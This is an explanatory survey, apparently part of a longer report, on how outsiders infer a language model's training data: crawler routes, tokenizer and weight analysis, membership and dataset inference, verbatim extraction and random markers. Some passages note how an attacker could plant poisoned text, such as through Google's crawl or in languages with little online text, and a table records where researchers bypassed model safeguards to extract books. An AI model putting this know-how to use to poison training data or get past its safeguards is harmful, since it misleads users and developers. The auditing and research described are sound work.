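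Seiden's results independently support one part of Reddit's account. Perplexity's chatbot repeated 16 markers that the test sites had served to Googlebot, so text collected by Google's crawler was reaching the chatbot in early 2026. The results don't show whether that text came through SerpApi.

At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to dismiss Reddit's central claim, that Perplexity and SerpApi had bypassed Google's protections (MLex, *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI*, 2026). He dismissed three of Reddit's six claims, including unfair competition and unjust enrichment. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would be enough if true, so he has not ruled on what the test post proves. He accepted that a system that blocks bots can legally count as an access control even if people can read the same pages freely. Loeb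 & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) quotes his comparison with a face-recognition lock that opens for residents but not for other visitors.

### When someone else does the crawling

In the Reddit case, a post allegedly went from Reddit to Google, then to a scraping company, and then to Perplexity. Reddit's log would show only Google's visit, because the scraping company would have taken the text from Google's servers.

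Even when a scraper visits the site, the log may not identify its customer. Reddit later amended its complaint to add that in January 2026 certain home internet addresses had begun requesting far more data than people could by browsing, and that one of the companies it was suing might be responsible. Perplexity quoted the passage in a filing and answered that nothing connected the requests to any of those companies, which seems fair from the evidence quoted.

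Common Crawl creates the same gap for training data, because any developer can download its archive without contacting the original site. An owner who blocks GPTBot but allows CCBot may still be supplying text to OpenAI, which names Common Crawl as a source. The owner can check whether the archive contains a page, but can't see who has downloaded the archive.

Markers help less here too, because every developer that uses the archive gets the version served to CCBot. If Wren produced the markers served to CCBot without searching the web, the owner would learn that the text had passed through Common Crawl, but not whether Wren's developer took it directly from the archive or from one of the many datasets derived from it.

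An owner can cut off these routes by blocking the intermediary, but blocking Googlebot generally means losing visitors from Google's search results, and few businesses can do without them. In the first round of Seiden's study, Qwen returned details from all 20 sites, and every matched marker came from a page served to Googlebot, so blocking only the crawlers that AI companies declare would have made little difference. An attacker can use the same route, because text on a page that Google collects may reach a chatbot whose own crawler has never visited the site.

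## What do a released tokenizer and weights reveal about hidden data?

A website's owner can see a crawler arrive but can't see which pages the developer keeps. Some traces of the training data, however, end up in files that developers publish. Wren's developer might release its tokenizer so that customers can calculate the cost of a request, as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have done. If Wren were an open-weight model, its parameters would be public too. Both files are products of the training process, and outsiders can study them on their own computers without sending the developer any queries.

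### How a tokenizer records frequencies

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, or BPE. The algorithm works on a sample of text that the developer chooses:

1. It splits the text into words and the words into bytes, which in plain English are single letters.
2. It counts every pair of neighbouring pieces and finds the most frequent one.
3. It joins that pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and adds the merge to the end of a list.
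4. It counts again, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants, which may be 200,000 tokens.

Suppose the sample contains "that" five times, "the" four times, "her" three times and "then" twice. The pair t+h occurs 11 times and h+e nine times, so the first merge makes "th". h+e then occurs only three times, because the h in "the" and "then" now belongs to "th". The most frequent pair is now th+e, with six occurrences, so the second merge makes "the".

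The list of merges therefore records which pair was most common in the sample at each step. The tokenizer applies the merges in the same order to split new text, so a developer who publishes a working tokenizer normally publishes the order too. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair is rare in prose and very common in program code, so the sample must have included a lot of code.

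### From merge order to a mixture

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked out how to turn such clues into percentages. Suppose Wren's tokenizer learned from two sources. Out of every 1,000 pairs, source A has 80 of t+h and 50 of e+r, while source B has 20 and 60. If A makes up a share *a* of the sample and the first merge was "th", then t+h must have been at least as common as e+r in the mixture:

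80a + 20(1 − a) ≥ 50a + 60(1 − a)

This simplifies to 70a ≥ 40, so A's share is at least 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

The second merge can set an upper limit on A's share. Once "th" exists, the algorithm can join it to "e". Suppose "th" is followed by "e" 60 times per 1,000 original pairs in A and 10 times in B. If the second merge was "er" instead, "er" must have been at least as common as "th" + "e" in the mixture. Then 50a + 60(1 − a) ≥ 60a + 10(1 − a), so A's share is at most 5/6 (about 83 per cent). The table shows how the order of the merges changes with A's share.

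| A's share | t+h | e+r | th+e | First two merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44 | 56 | 30 | "er", then "th" |
| 70% | 62 | 53 | 45 | "th", then "er" |
| 90% | 74 | 51 | 55 | "th", then "the" |

Two merges leave a wide range, but a real tokenizer has tens of thousands, and each winning pair beat every other pair available at that step. If α₁, α₂ and so on are the shares of the sources, and c₁(m) is how often source 1 contains the winning pair m at that step, then for every losing pair p:

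α₁c₁(m) + α₂c₂(m) + … ≥ α₁c₁(p) + α₂c₂(p) + …

Together these inequalities can confine the shares to a very small range. The outsider doesn't have the developer's files and has to count pairs in other samples of the same kinds of text, so the counts will be slightly off and some inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase's team therefore allowed the solution to break an inequality for a penalty, and looked for the shares with the lowest total penalty. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The full version can have tens of billions of inequalities, so the solver starts with a few, finds an answer, adds the inequalities that the answer breaks, and repeats until an answer breaks no new ones. Solving the problem took up to a day for the hardest commercial tokenizers.

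The team tested the method on tokenizers it had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of five languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of five kinds of text, such as books, Wikipedia and other web pages, the estimates were off by a little over one point, because English books and web pages use mostly the same words. Random guesses were off by about 20 points in both cases.

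Accuracy depends heavily on having samples that match the training data. In another test, the tokenizers had learned from web pages in ten languages, but the team counted pairs in Wikipedia articles. The typical error rose about a hundredfold, to 1.7 points. An estimate with that error is still much better than guessing and can tell a major source from a minor one, but an outsider studying a closed model can't know how well the samples match.

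### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to tokenizers that companies had released. The models are old, but it is still useful to compare the results with what the developers had disclosed.

| Tokenizer | Estimated sample | What the developer had disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English, including 15% books | English web pages linked from Reddit |
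| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 3% non-English text | An early model in the family used text and code |
| GPT-4o | 39% non-English text | The model was more multilingual |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English | Very little |
| Llama | 23% books, 11% English web pages | For the model itself, 4.5% books and 82% web pages |

The estimates for languages and code are the most convincing, since they agree with what the companies had said and the method is best at separating such different kinds of text. The figures for books are more doubtful. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 7 to 26 per cent of the training data for every tokenizer they studied, and suggest that developers may favour books because books use more standard vocabulary. The method may also have counted other carefully edited prose as books, because it divided English into only four categories.

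A mixture estimate shows someone planning to plant text which kinds of source a developer used, but doesn't name the sources. It can still reveal weak spots, such as languages with little text online, where a small amount of poisoned text has more effect. In GPT-4o's tokenizer sample, 68 languages each made up at least 0.1 per cent of the text. A tokenizer may also reveal a developer's interest in a new language before a model does, because developers often design tokenizers with future models in mind.

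### How common was a single token?

A token's position in the merge list also roughly indicates its frequency, because early merges tend to be common strings. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this to estimate any given token's share of a hidden sample in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*

They first trained tokenizers on text they had, in four languages and four subject areas, and plotted each token's position against its frequency. On logarithmic scales, the plots all had much the same shape, even for English and Japanese: a broad band of points that slopes downwards. The band is broad partly because later merges use up earlier tokens. "Th" may be one of the first merges, but it becomes much rarer as a separate token once "the", "that" and "this" are tokens too.

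To estimate a token's frequency in the hidden sample, the researchers draw up to 14 lines through the band at different heights. Each line gives one candidate frequency at the token's position. They then average the candidates, weighting each by how many known tokens lie close to it. An investigator could use this method to estimate how often the name of a forum or product appeared, provided the name is a single token.

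The paper reports errors as low as 3.00 per cent in controlled tests where the researchers knew the true frequencies. They also tested the method on two released tokenizers whose training text is public, and got errors of about 5.7 per cent for SmolLM, a small open model from Hugging Face, and 4.9 per cent for Pythia, a research model.

These percentages are probably less precise than they sound. The paper labels the Pythia figures as errors in the logarithm of the frequency. For a token that makes up one millionth of the text, the base-10 logarithm is −6, so a 5 per cent error is 0.3, which makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two. The other figures have no such label, but they are probably on the same scale because the method estimates logarithms throughout. If so, even a 3 per cent error would make the estimate for such a token about 50 per cent too high or a third too low. Estimates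 this accurate would be enough to tell a common phrase from a rare one, but not to count documents.

When added up by language or subject, Zhang and colleagues' estimates were closer to the true mixture than those from Hayase's method. On SmolLM, their error was about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for Hayase's method. The two sets of text in these tests came from different collections, a condition in which Hayase's method is known to be less accurate. Neither team could check its figures for ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek, because the developers have released the vocabularies but not the training text.

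### Did the sample include one website?

A single token can help an investigator check for a particular source. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers contain "davidjl", a string from one Reddit user's data. Hardly anyone else would write it, so its presence suggests that the tokenizers' training sample included text from Reddit.

Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, turned this kind of observation into a test. Membership inference usually means testing whether one item was in the training data, and here the item is a whole website. The researchers took 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites, picked half the sites at random and trained a target tokenizer on them. Then, acting as outsiders, they tried to identify which sites they had used.

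For each site, the outsider trains dozens of "shadow" tokenizers, some with the site's pages and some without. If the target tokenizer has many of the tokens that appear only when the site is included, the site was probably in its training sample. Training 96 shadow tokenizers took a little over two hours, whereas a comparable experiment with full language models would be far too expensive for most people.

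With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the test reached an AUC of 0.771, meaning it scored a random site from the sample higher than a random site from outside it 77 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. For sites with 800 to 1,200 pages, the AUC was 0.882. Smaller vocabularies leaked less, and the best AUC at 80,000 tokens was 0.693.

Comparing the order of the merges didn't work at all, which is surprising given how much Hayase's team got out of it. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, offer an explanation. They treat the vocabulary as a list of strings that reached some minimum frequency θ:

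frequency in the rest of the sample + frequency on the site ≥ θ

Suppose θ is 100, and a string appears 70 times in the rest of the sample. If a site uses it 40 times, the string becomes a token only because of that site. A string that appears 5,000 times elsewhere becomes a token with or without the site. One site among thousands therefore hardly affects the ranking of common pairs, which a mixture estimate depends on, but it can push a few rare strings over θ.

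Their own test measures how much of a site's text falls on rare tokens and compares the result with that from shadow tokenizers trained without the site. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, this raised the AUC to 0.875 using only 20 shadow tokenizers. Set to flag at most 1 per cent of the sites outside the sample, the test caught 36.8 per cent of those inside, slightly more than the older test's 34.6 per cent. With small vocabularies, the older test caught more at the same 1 per cent limit.

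Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 sites, 100 of which were in the sample. The test would flag about 37 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so about four in five flags would be right. It would miss about 63 sites that were in the sample, so an unflagged site could still have been in it.

A developer can partly hide the signal by deleting rare tokens, but this makes the tokenizer less efficient. When Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens that revealed a site, the tokenizer split the site's text into unusually many pieces, and a test for this splitting reached an AUC of 0.694. Deleting roughly 115,000 tokens, more than half the vocabulary, lowered the AUC to about 0.59. Adding randomness to the merge order made almost no difference.

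All of these results come from samples of English web pages, and the outsider knew how the developer built the tokenizer and had similar text to train on. A commercial tokenizer probably learns from much more text than the roughly 800,000 pages in this experiment. The limit θ would then be higher, so a site of a few hundred pages could push fewer strings over it. A large forum would still be easier to detect.

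### Why the tokenizer's data may not be the model's

Each of these methods describes the text that the tokenizer learned from, so an outsider has to assume that the model's training data is similar. That assumption can be unreliable, as Llama shows. Tong and colleagues list Llama's tokenizer as trained on the model's pre-training data, but Hayase's estimate of the tokenizer's data has about five times as many books as Meta reported for the model. They could both be right if Meta built the tokenizer from the same sources in different proportions. A developer could also train the tokenizer on separate data to mislead outsiders.

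Some developers reuse another model's tokenizer. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's, so anyone analysing the whole list would mostly be studying OpenAI's sample. Hayase's team therefore analysed only the 27,744 merges that Meta had added, of which 48 per cent came from non-English text. Similarly, Pythia and the first OLMo models use the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an older open model.

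A tokenizer can also be much older than the model that uses it. OpenAI introduced the o200k tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024 and still used it for GPT-5 and gpt-oss in 2025. An investigator can learn nothing from its merges about pages that OpenAI collected between those releases.

Finally, the developer may filter the model's data more strictly than the tokenizer's. The o200k vocabulary contains many phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography websites. These phrases must have been common in the tokenizer's sample, but OpenAI could have removed them before training any model, and one would have to examine a model to find out whether it did.

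### Odd phrases in gpt-oss

The gpt-oss weights that OpenAI released include an embedding for every token, which is a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In September 2025 an outside researcher used these weights to measure the length of each embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, around 2 in length, while the longest were over 200. Most of the short ones were reserved codes and bytes that never occur in valid text. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, so a token that never appears may end up with a short embedding. Among ordinary English tokens, " accordingly" and " code" had some of the longest embeddings, which the researcher took as a possible sign that training had ended with reasoning about code. Among tokens in other scripts, many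 of the longest belonged to the gambling and pornography phrases.

A long embedding alone doesn't show that the model was trained on the phrase, so the researcher asked several models to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. The researcher included GPT-5, whose weights are secret, because it shares the tokenizer. A model receives each of these phrases as a single number rather than as characters, so it is unlikely to translate the phrase reliably unless the token appeared in its training data. GPT-5 got 18 of the phrases right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4 translated all of them correctly, which suggests that the phrases weren't hard to translate and that the failures came from the way OpenAI's tokenizer packs them into single tokens.

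The training data for GPT-5 and gpt-oss seems to have included phrases that appear on adult websites. The researcher concluded that OpenAI's data included them because they came from those websites, but they could have come from GitHub, which hosts spam pages full of such phrases and lists of banned words that programmers use to filter them out. The phrases that the models recognised tended to get more search results on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448. This doesn't prove that the models learned them from GitHub, since phrases that are common there may be common everywhere.

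The lengths of the embeddings are harder still to interpret. Readers of the analysis objected that many things affect them, including differences in how weight decay works across set-ups and the fact that some models use the same weights to read and produce tokens. The results support this objection, since many phrases that no model could translate had long embeddings, while a simple account of weight decay would predict short ones. The translation test is therefore better evidence than the lengths, which mainly helped the researcher decide which tokens to try.

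An attacker would learn little from this finding about where to place text, but it suggests that some spam got through OpenAI's filters. It also shows that releasing one model can help outsiders study a closed model that shares parts with it.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models often release both the base model and the post-trained one. Any difference between the two comes from post-training. Comparing the two models' internal activity or predictions on ordinary text can be enough to identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning, according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) and *Diff Mining* (2026).

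Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find a set of documents that could have produced the difference. Training on a document pushes the parameters slightly in some direction. If one subtracts the base model's parameters from the finished model's, the result is the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. Their method, SELECT, searches a large collection of public text for documents that push the same way:

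1. For tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, the finished model labels every candidate document.
2. SELECT calculates each document's push, using only the model's last layer to save time. It does this at several points on a straight line between the base model and the finished one, because the real steps in between are secret.
3. It adds documents to the set one at a time, so that their combined push points towards the finished model.

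Choosing documents by their combined push avoids picking several that all move the model the same way. For example, fine-tuning might raise both parameters of a two-parameter model by 3. One document pushes the first parameter up by 2, another pushes it up by 1.9, and a third pushes the second parameter up by 1.5. The first two score highest individually, but together they leave the second parameter unchanged. The first and third together come much closer to the direction of the fine-tuning change. In the experiments, picking the documents with the highest individual scores did worse than picking at random.

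The team fine-tuned models on known datasets, then gave SELECT only the weights and a pool of other text. For the three classification tasks in the table, SELECT chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which were in the original training set. The team then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the selected passages.

| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | Original data |
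|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBpedia (14 kinds of article) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film review) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

In another test, the team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on web documents. Perplexity (lower is better) was 3.3 after training on random replacements, 2.3 with SELECT's replacements and 2.0 with the original documents. So for some tasks, someone with both sets of weights can get most of the benefit of the secret data without having it, which matters to a developer who regards the data as a trade secret.

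The documents SELECT chooses don't establish where the data came from. SELECT can only choose from the pool it is given, and in the AG News test it returned Wikipedia passages for a model trained on news stories. Many different sets of documents can change a model's weights in the same way, so the weights don't identify one set. In the Llama test, the chosen documents were much better for training than random ones but hardly any closer to the originals. Their distance in meaning from the originals was 1.329, against 1.331 for random documents, and they shared no more vocabulary with the originals than random documents did.

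The result might be more revealing if the pool included the real data. As Morris and colleagues mixed a larger share of the original examples into the pool, the selected set became more like the original data. Random picks would also improve as that share grew, so this alone doesn't show that SELECT can pick out the real examples. An investigator who suspected a particular public dataset would need a separate test to confirm it.

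*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of comparison to estimate proportions, much as Hayase's team did for tokenizers. It also fills in points between the base and finished models. It measures how strongly examples from each category push towards the finished model, then uses a small neural network to convert these measurements into proportions. The researchers trained that network on short fine-tuning runs whose data mixtures they chose.

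The average error was 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, where assuming equal shares would have given 15.4. The categories were divisions within a single dataset, such as news topics or star ratings, and the method needs labelled examples from the same source as the secret data. Someone studying Wren would therefore have to know or guess the source before applying WARP to estimate how much of each category the developer had used.

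Both methods also need the base model. They are unlikely to work on pre-training data, because developers rarely publish the random initial weights and the dataset is vastly larger. If Wren's developer released only the finished model, an outsider would have no earlier version to subtract. If it released no weights, the remaining evidence would be the text Wren writes.

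## Can a model's outputs show that it was trained on a particular dataset?

If Wren's developer releases no files, an outsider can still test how Wren responds to text. A language model usually predicts a passage slightly better after training on it, and occasionally learns a passage well enough to recite it. But a model may also predict a passage well because the passage is easy or because the model was trained on similar ones. Much of the research on these tests is about ruling out these other explanations.

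### Measuring loss

Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data, began with simpler models. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested it on classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One dataset held hospital discharge records, so learning that it included someone could reveal that they had been in hospital.

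Tests on language models mostly rely on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose Wren gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is about 1.21. If training on the phrase raises the last probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.86.

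An outsider has only the finished model, so they get just one of these figures. A loss of 0.86 could mean that Wren trained on the phrase or that the phrase is predictable. The text of a common software licence, for example, has a low loss in almost any model. Some tests try to correct for this by comparing the loss with how far a file-compression program can shrink the text, or by looking only at the least likely tokens. If the outsider has a second model that never trained on the text, they can compare the two losses, since a text that is merely predictable should have a low loss in both.

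### One document at a time

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) evaluated these tests in an unusually well-controlled experiment. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute had published everything needed to repeat its last stage of training before post-training. The team paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to train on. They repeated the stage with the chosen documents replacing a small part of the original data, and compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which had trained without those documents.

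The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with the chosen document in each pair inserted into the training data once. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2 per cent more probable on average. The chosen document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs, so the effect was real. But documents varied so much that the test could not reliably tell whether any one of them had been used. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of the unused documents by mistake, the main test identified 3.8 per cent of the used ones, and a refined version identified 8.8 per cent. Without a comparison model, the best score had an AUC of 0.566, barely better than guessing.

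Single documents leave weak traces partly because a large model typically trains on each one only once or a few times, among trillions of other tokens. Later training also overwrites these traces. For documents inserted early in a training stage, at most 21 per cent of the initial effect remained by the end of that stage.

Some documents were easier to detect. With a separate threshold for short, often formulaic posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the test caught 52 per cent of them. Detection also rose with repetition, from about 6 per cent of scientific papers after one exposure to 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight, although the figures for repeated papers rest on roughly 100 pairs each. Post-training left 89 per cent of the average effect in place, so a developer can't count on it to remove the evidence.

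### Adding up many documents

Dataset inference combines the weak signals from many items. Suppose a publisher suspects that Wren trained on its archive. It scores *n* articles from the archive and *n* similar articles that Wren can't have trained on, such as unpublished ones. If *d* is the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations, a t-test gives:

t = d × √(n/2)

With a gap of 0.05 and 2,000 articles on each side, t is about 1.6, and a value that high would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. With 10,000 articles on each side, the same gap gives a t of about 3.5, and a value that high would occur by chance about once in 5,000 tries.

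Now suppose Wren never trained on the archive, but an editor has made the published articles tidier than the unpublished ones. If the tidier style improves their scores by 0.05 standard deviations, the calculation is the same and t is again 3.5. The test can detect a difference between the two sets but not its cause, and adding more articles makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

In the coin-toss experiment, 13 pairs were enough to detect training 80 per cent of the time. This number was small because the close comparison model and careful matching had raised the gap to 0.71 standard deviations, and the number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. An outsider would rarely have such a good comparison model. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier published version of the same model for comparison.

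Matching the kinds of text being compared mattered even more. The team compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, and the model had trained on neither. In more than 99.9 per cent of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers. The model had trained on many other arXiv papers, which made all arXiv papers easier for it to predict. This made the unused papers about 4 per cent more predictable per token, while being in the training data added only another 2 per cent.

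### The June 2026 audit

Researchers often test dataset inference on models and data that suit it. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (June 2026), Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tried three methods in more realistic conditions, on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In about a third of the tests, they checked whether a model had trained on a benchmark, a set of questions for measuring a model's abilities. The rest used parts of the Pile or post-training data for a family of Polish-language models. Benchmarks usually have a training portion, which developers may train on, and a test portion, which they should not.

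Only 201 of the 335 evaluations (60 per cent) were correct. The table adds up the results for each method, counting inconclusive answers as wrong.

| Method | What it compares | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The suspect data and real data the model hasn't trained on | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspect data and imitations written by another model | 25 of 47 |
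| CoDeC | Predictions with and without an example from the same dataset | 71 of 144 |

These scores are worse than they look, because in about two thirds of the evaluations the model had not trained on the data in question. Always answering "not trained" would have been right about 220 times, though it would have missed every real case, and the methods did find some.

LLM Dataset Inference did well when the comparison data closely resembled the suspect data. It was right in 28 of 32 tests on the Pile, a dataset with a test portion drawn at random from the same sources. But it reported that all three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, when none had. A benchmark's training and test portions can differ in difficulty or style, which may have caused the t-test's false positives. The method also missed all seven medical models that had trained on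 a set of medical exam questions.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids the need for real unseen data by training a small model on part of the suspect dataset and using it to generate imitations of the rest. In the audit, this model was trained on only about 2,000 documents, and its imitations were poor. A simple classifier could tell them from real text without using the suspect model, so the difference in quality hid any evidence that the suspect model had been trained on the dataset. When the imitations came from a generator trained on nearly all of each source, the method's score on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

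CoDeC measures how often showing a model an example from a dataset worsens its predictions of another item from that dataset. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the example should help by showing the format and vocabulary. If the model already knows the dataset, the example should help less or even make predictions worse. But a model trained on half of a dataset also knows the format of the other half, so both halves get similar scores. CoDeC was better at separating broad groups of data. In OLMo 2, pre-training sources scored highest on average, followed by post-training sets and then benchmarks kept for evaluation.

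The audit also covered models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, whose training data are partly secret. It flagged most of them on at least some benchmarks, but Google's Gemma 3 models had unusually low scores. Zarzecki and colleagues inferred that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but nobody outside Google can check this.

### Tests without real held-out data

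Several proposals from 2026 try to avoid having to find comparable data that the model hasn't seen. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings that already occur in the suspect data, such as file hashes and shortened web addresses. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format, so the researchers made 127 alternatives for each real string and ranked all 128 by the probability the model assigned them. If the model hadn't trained on the data, the real strings' ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128.

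With 100 real strings per dataset, the method detected training in all 31 tests on data that the models had used. It raised no false alarms in seven tests on data they hadn't used, but seven tests are too few to establish a low error rate. The method also requires the suspect data to contain enough such strings, which code often does and novels do less often. If a string appeared on several websites, the test shows that the model learned it but not from which site.

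Looking inside the model may give a stronger signal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, calculate how a model's parameters would change if it trained on a given text. Text the model has already seen should produce smaller and more concentrated changes. A classifier trained on these patterns reached AUCs of 0.90 or more on four benchmarks.

Differences between the texts themselves, which also skewed the t-test, may partly explain the result. On a harder benchmark, where the two sets of texts were more alike, the AUC was only 0.57 to 0.59 for pages from Common Crawl and 0.63 to 0.65 for Wikipedia. A classifier trained on one benchmark also did poorly on another, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68. The method needs the model's weights and texts already known to be in or out of the training data, so it can't be used on a closed chatbot.

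A rights holder may also want to know how much of a collection a developer used. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) estimate this share for image generators in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*. They make altered copies of the suspect pictures with a different kind of generator and treat the copies as unseen data. They also pass the originals through part of that generator, so that both sets have the same artificial flaws. On one model, the estimates were off by about 6 percentage points on average. The method has not been tried on text.

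Most of these tests need the probability the model assigns to each token, which anyone can calculate from an open-weight model. The companies behind closed chatbots often don't provide these probabilities, so outsiders have only the model's answers.

### Reciting text word for word

A long recitation is much stronger evidence that a model was trained on a text than a slightly low loss, because a model is very unlikely to produce a page of a novel by chance. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* why short matches are not enough. They gave a large OLMo 2 model the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones, and checked whether it continued them exactly.

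The model correctly reproduced ten-token continuations for 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on, but also for about 1.8 per cent of those it hadn't. About a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore be due to ordinary predictability. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 per cent and close to zero, so longer matches are better evidence of training but much rarer.

Even a long match is evidence of training only if the wording came from the model and not from the prompt. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026), Cooper criticised a paper that reported chatbots could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books after extra training. The paper's main measure counted matches of only five words, pooled from about 100 times as much text as the book contained. The prompts included detailed summaries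 of the passages, which could give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the paper also found real recitations of hundreds of words, but thinks the headline figures are invalid. He made his criticism public because people considering lawsuits had asked him about using the paper as evidence.

In August and September 2025, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. It counted only long, nearly exact passages. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book a single run recovered from each model.

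| Model | Share of the book | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a fair ranking. Harry Potter was also an unusually favourable choice, since most of the team's experiments on 11 books still in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less. Models can also recite code. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, after finding that leading models could reproduce its reference solutions almost word for word.

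A model's failure to recite a text proves very little about whether it trained on that text. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained on Books3, the pirated book collection from the lawsuits. Cooper and colleagues examined four books from Books3, comparing each with a newer book by the same author that the model can't have memorized. By this comparison, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, although it had trained on both. Much of the memorized text would also be impractical to extract. Only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* would probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

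Models are more likely to recite famous texts, which appear many times online, so a recited passage doesn't show where the developer got it. A model might learn a chapter of Harry Potter from a pirate library, a fan site or hundreds of separate quotations. The recited chapter is therefore a poor clue for an attacker looking for a place to put new text.

### Markers chosen at random

To prove that Wren trained on an article, the article's owner would have to show how often the membership inference test gives a positive result for a model that was not trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can work out this rate for ordinary text. Doing so would require training copies of the model without the article, and outsiders have neither the rest of the data nor the money to do that.

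Comparing the article with newer ones again raises the problem of different styles and subjects. An unpublished draft isn't a safe comparison either, because other websites may have quoted the published version. A model trained on those sites would assign the published version a higher probability than the draft, even if it had not trained on the article itself.

The coin toss in Banaei's experiment avoided this problem, and an owner can do something similar before publishing. Suppose a newspaper generates 10,000 random codes, picks one at random, and prints it at the bottom of its articles, keeping the other 9,999 secret. When a new version of Wren comes out, the newspaper measures the model's loss on every code and ranks the codes from lowest loss to highest.

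If Wren never trained on the printed code, its ranking has nothing to do with the draw. Wren may find some codes easier than others, but only ten of the 10,000 can be in the top ten, and the newspaper had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing one of those. In general, if the owner draws one marker from N and counts a place in the top k as a match:

chance of a false accusation ≤ k/N

This holds however Wren works and whatever else it trained on. The owner needs no copy of the model and no matching articles, because the published code differs from the unpublished ones only in having been chosen at random. The choice has to be random. A trap sentence that the owner makes up lacks this guarantee, because nobody knows how a model that had never trained on it would rate it.

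Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested two kinds of marker: a random string at the end of each document, and letters replaced with lookalikes from other alphabets, which readers wouldn't notice but which change how the text is tokenized. They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, where the markers were hashes that people had already posted on StackExchange. They could reliably detect a hash if it had occurred at least 90 times in the training data.

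The main weakness of trap sentences is that they must be repeated many times. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports on a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Traps of under 50 tokens had no useful effect even when repeated up to 100 times, though longer ones repeated up to 1,000 times did. Few owners would want to print the same odd sentence 1,000 times, and a developer that removes repeated passages might delete it.

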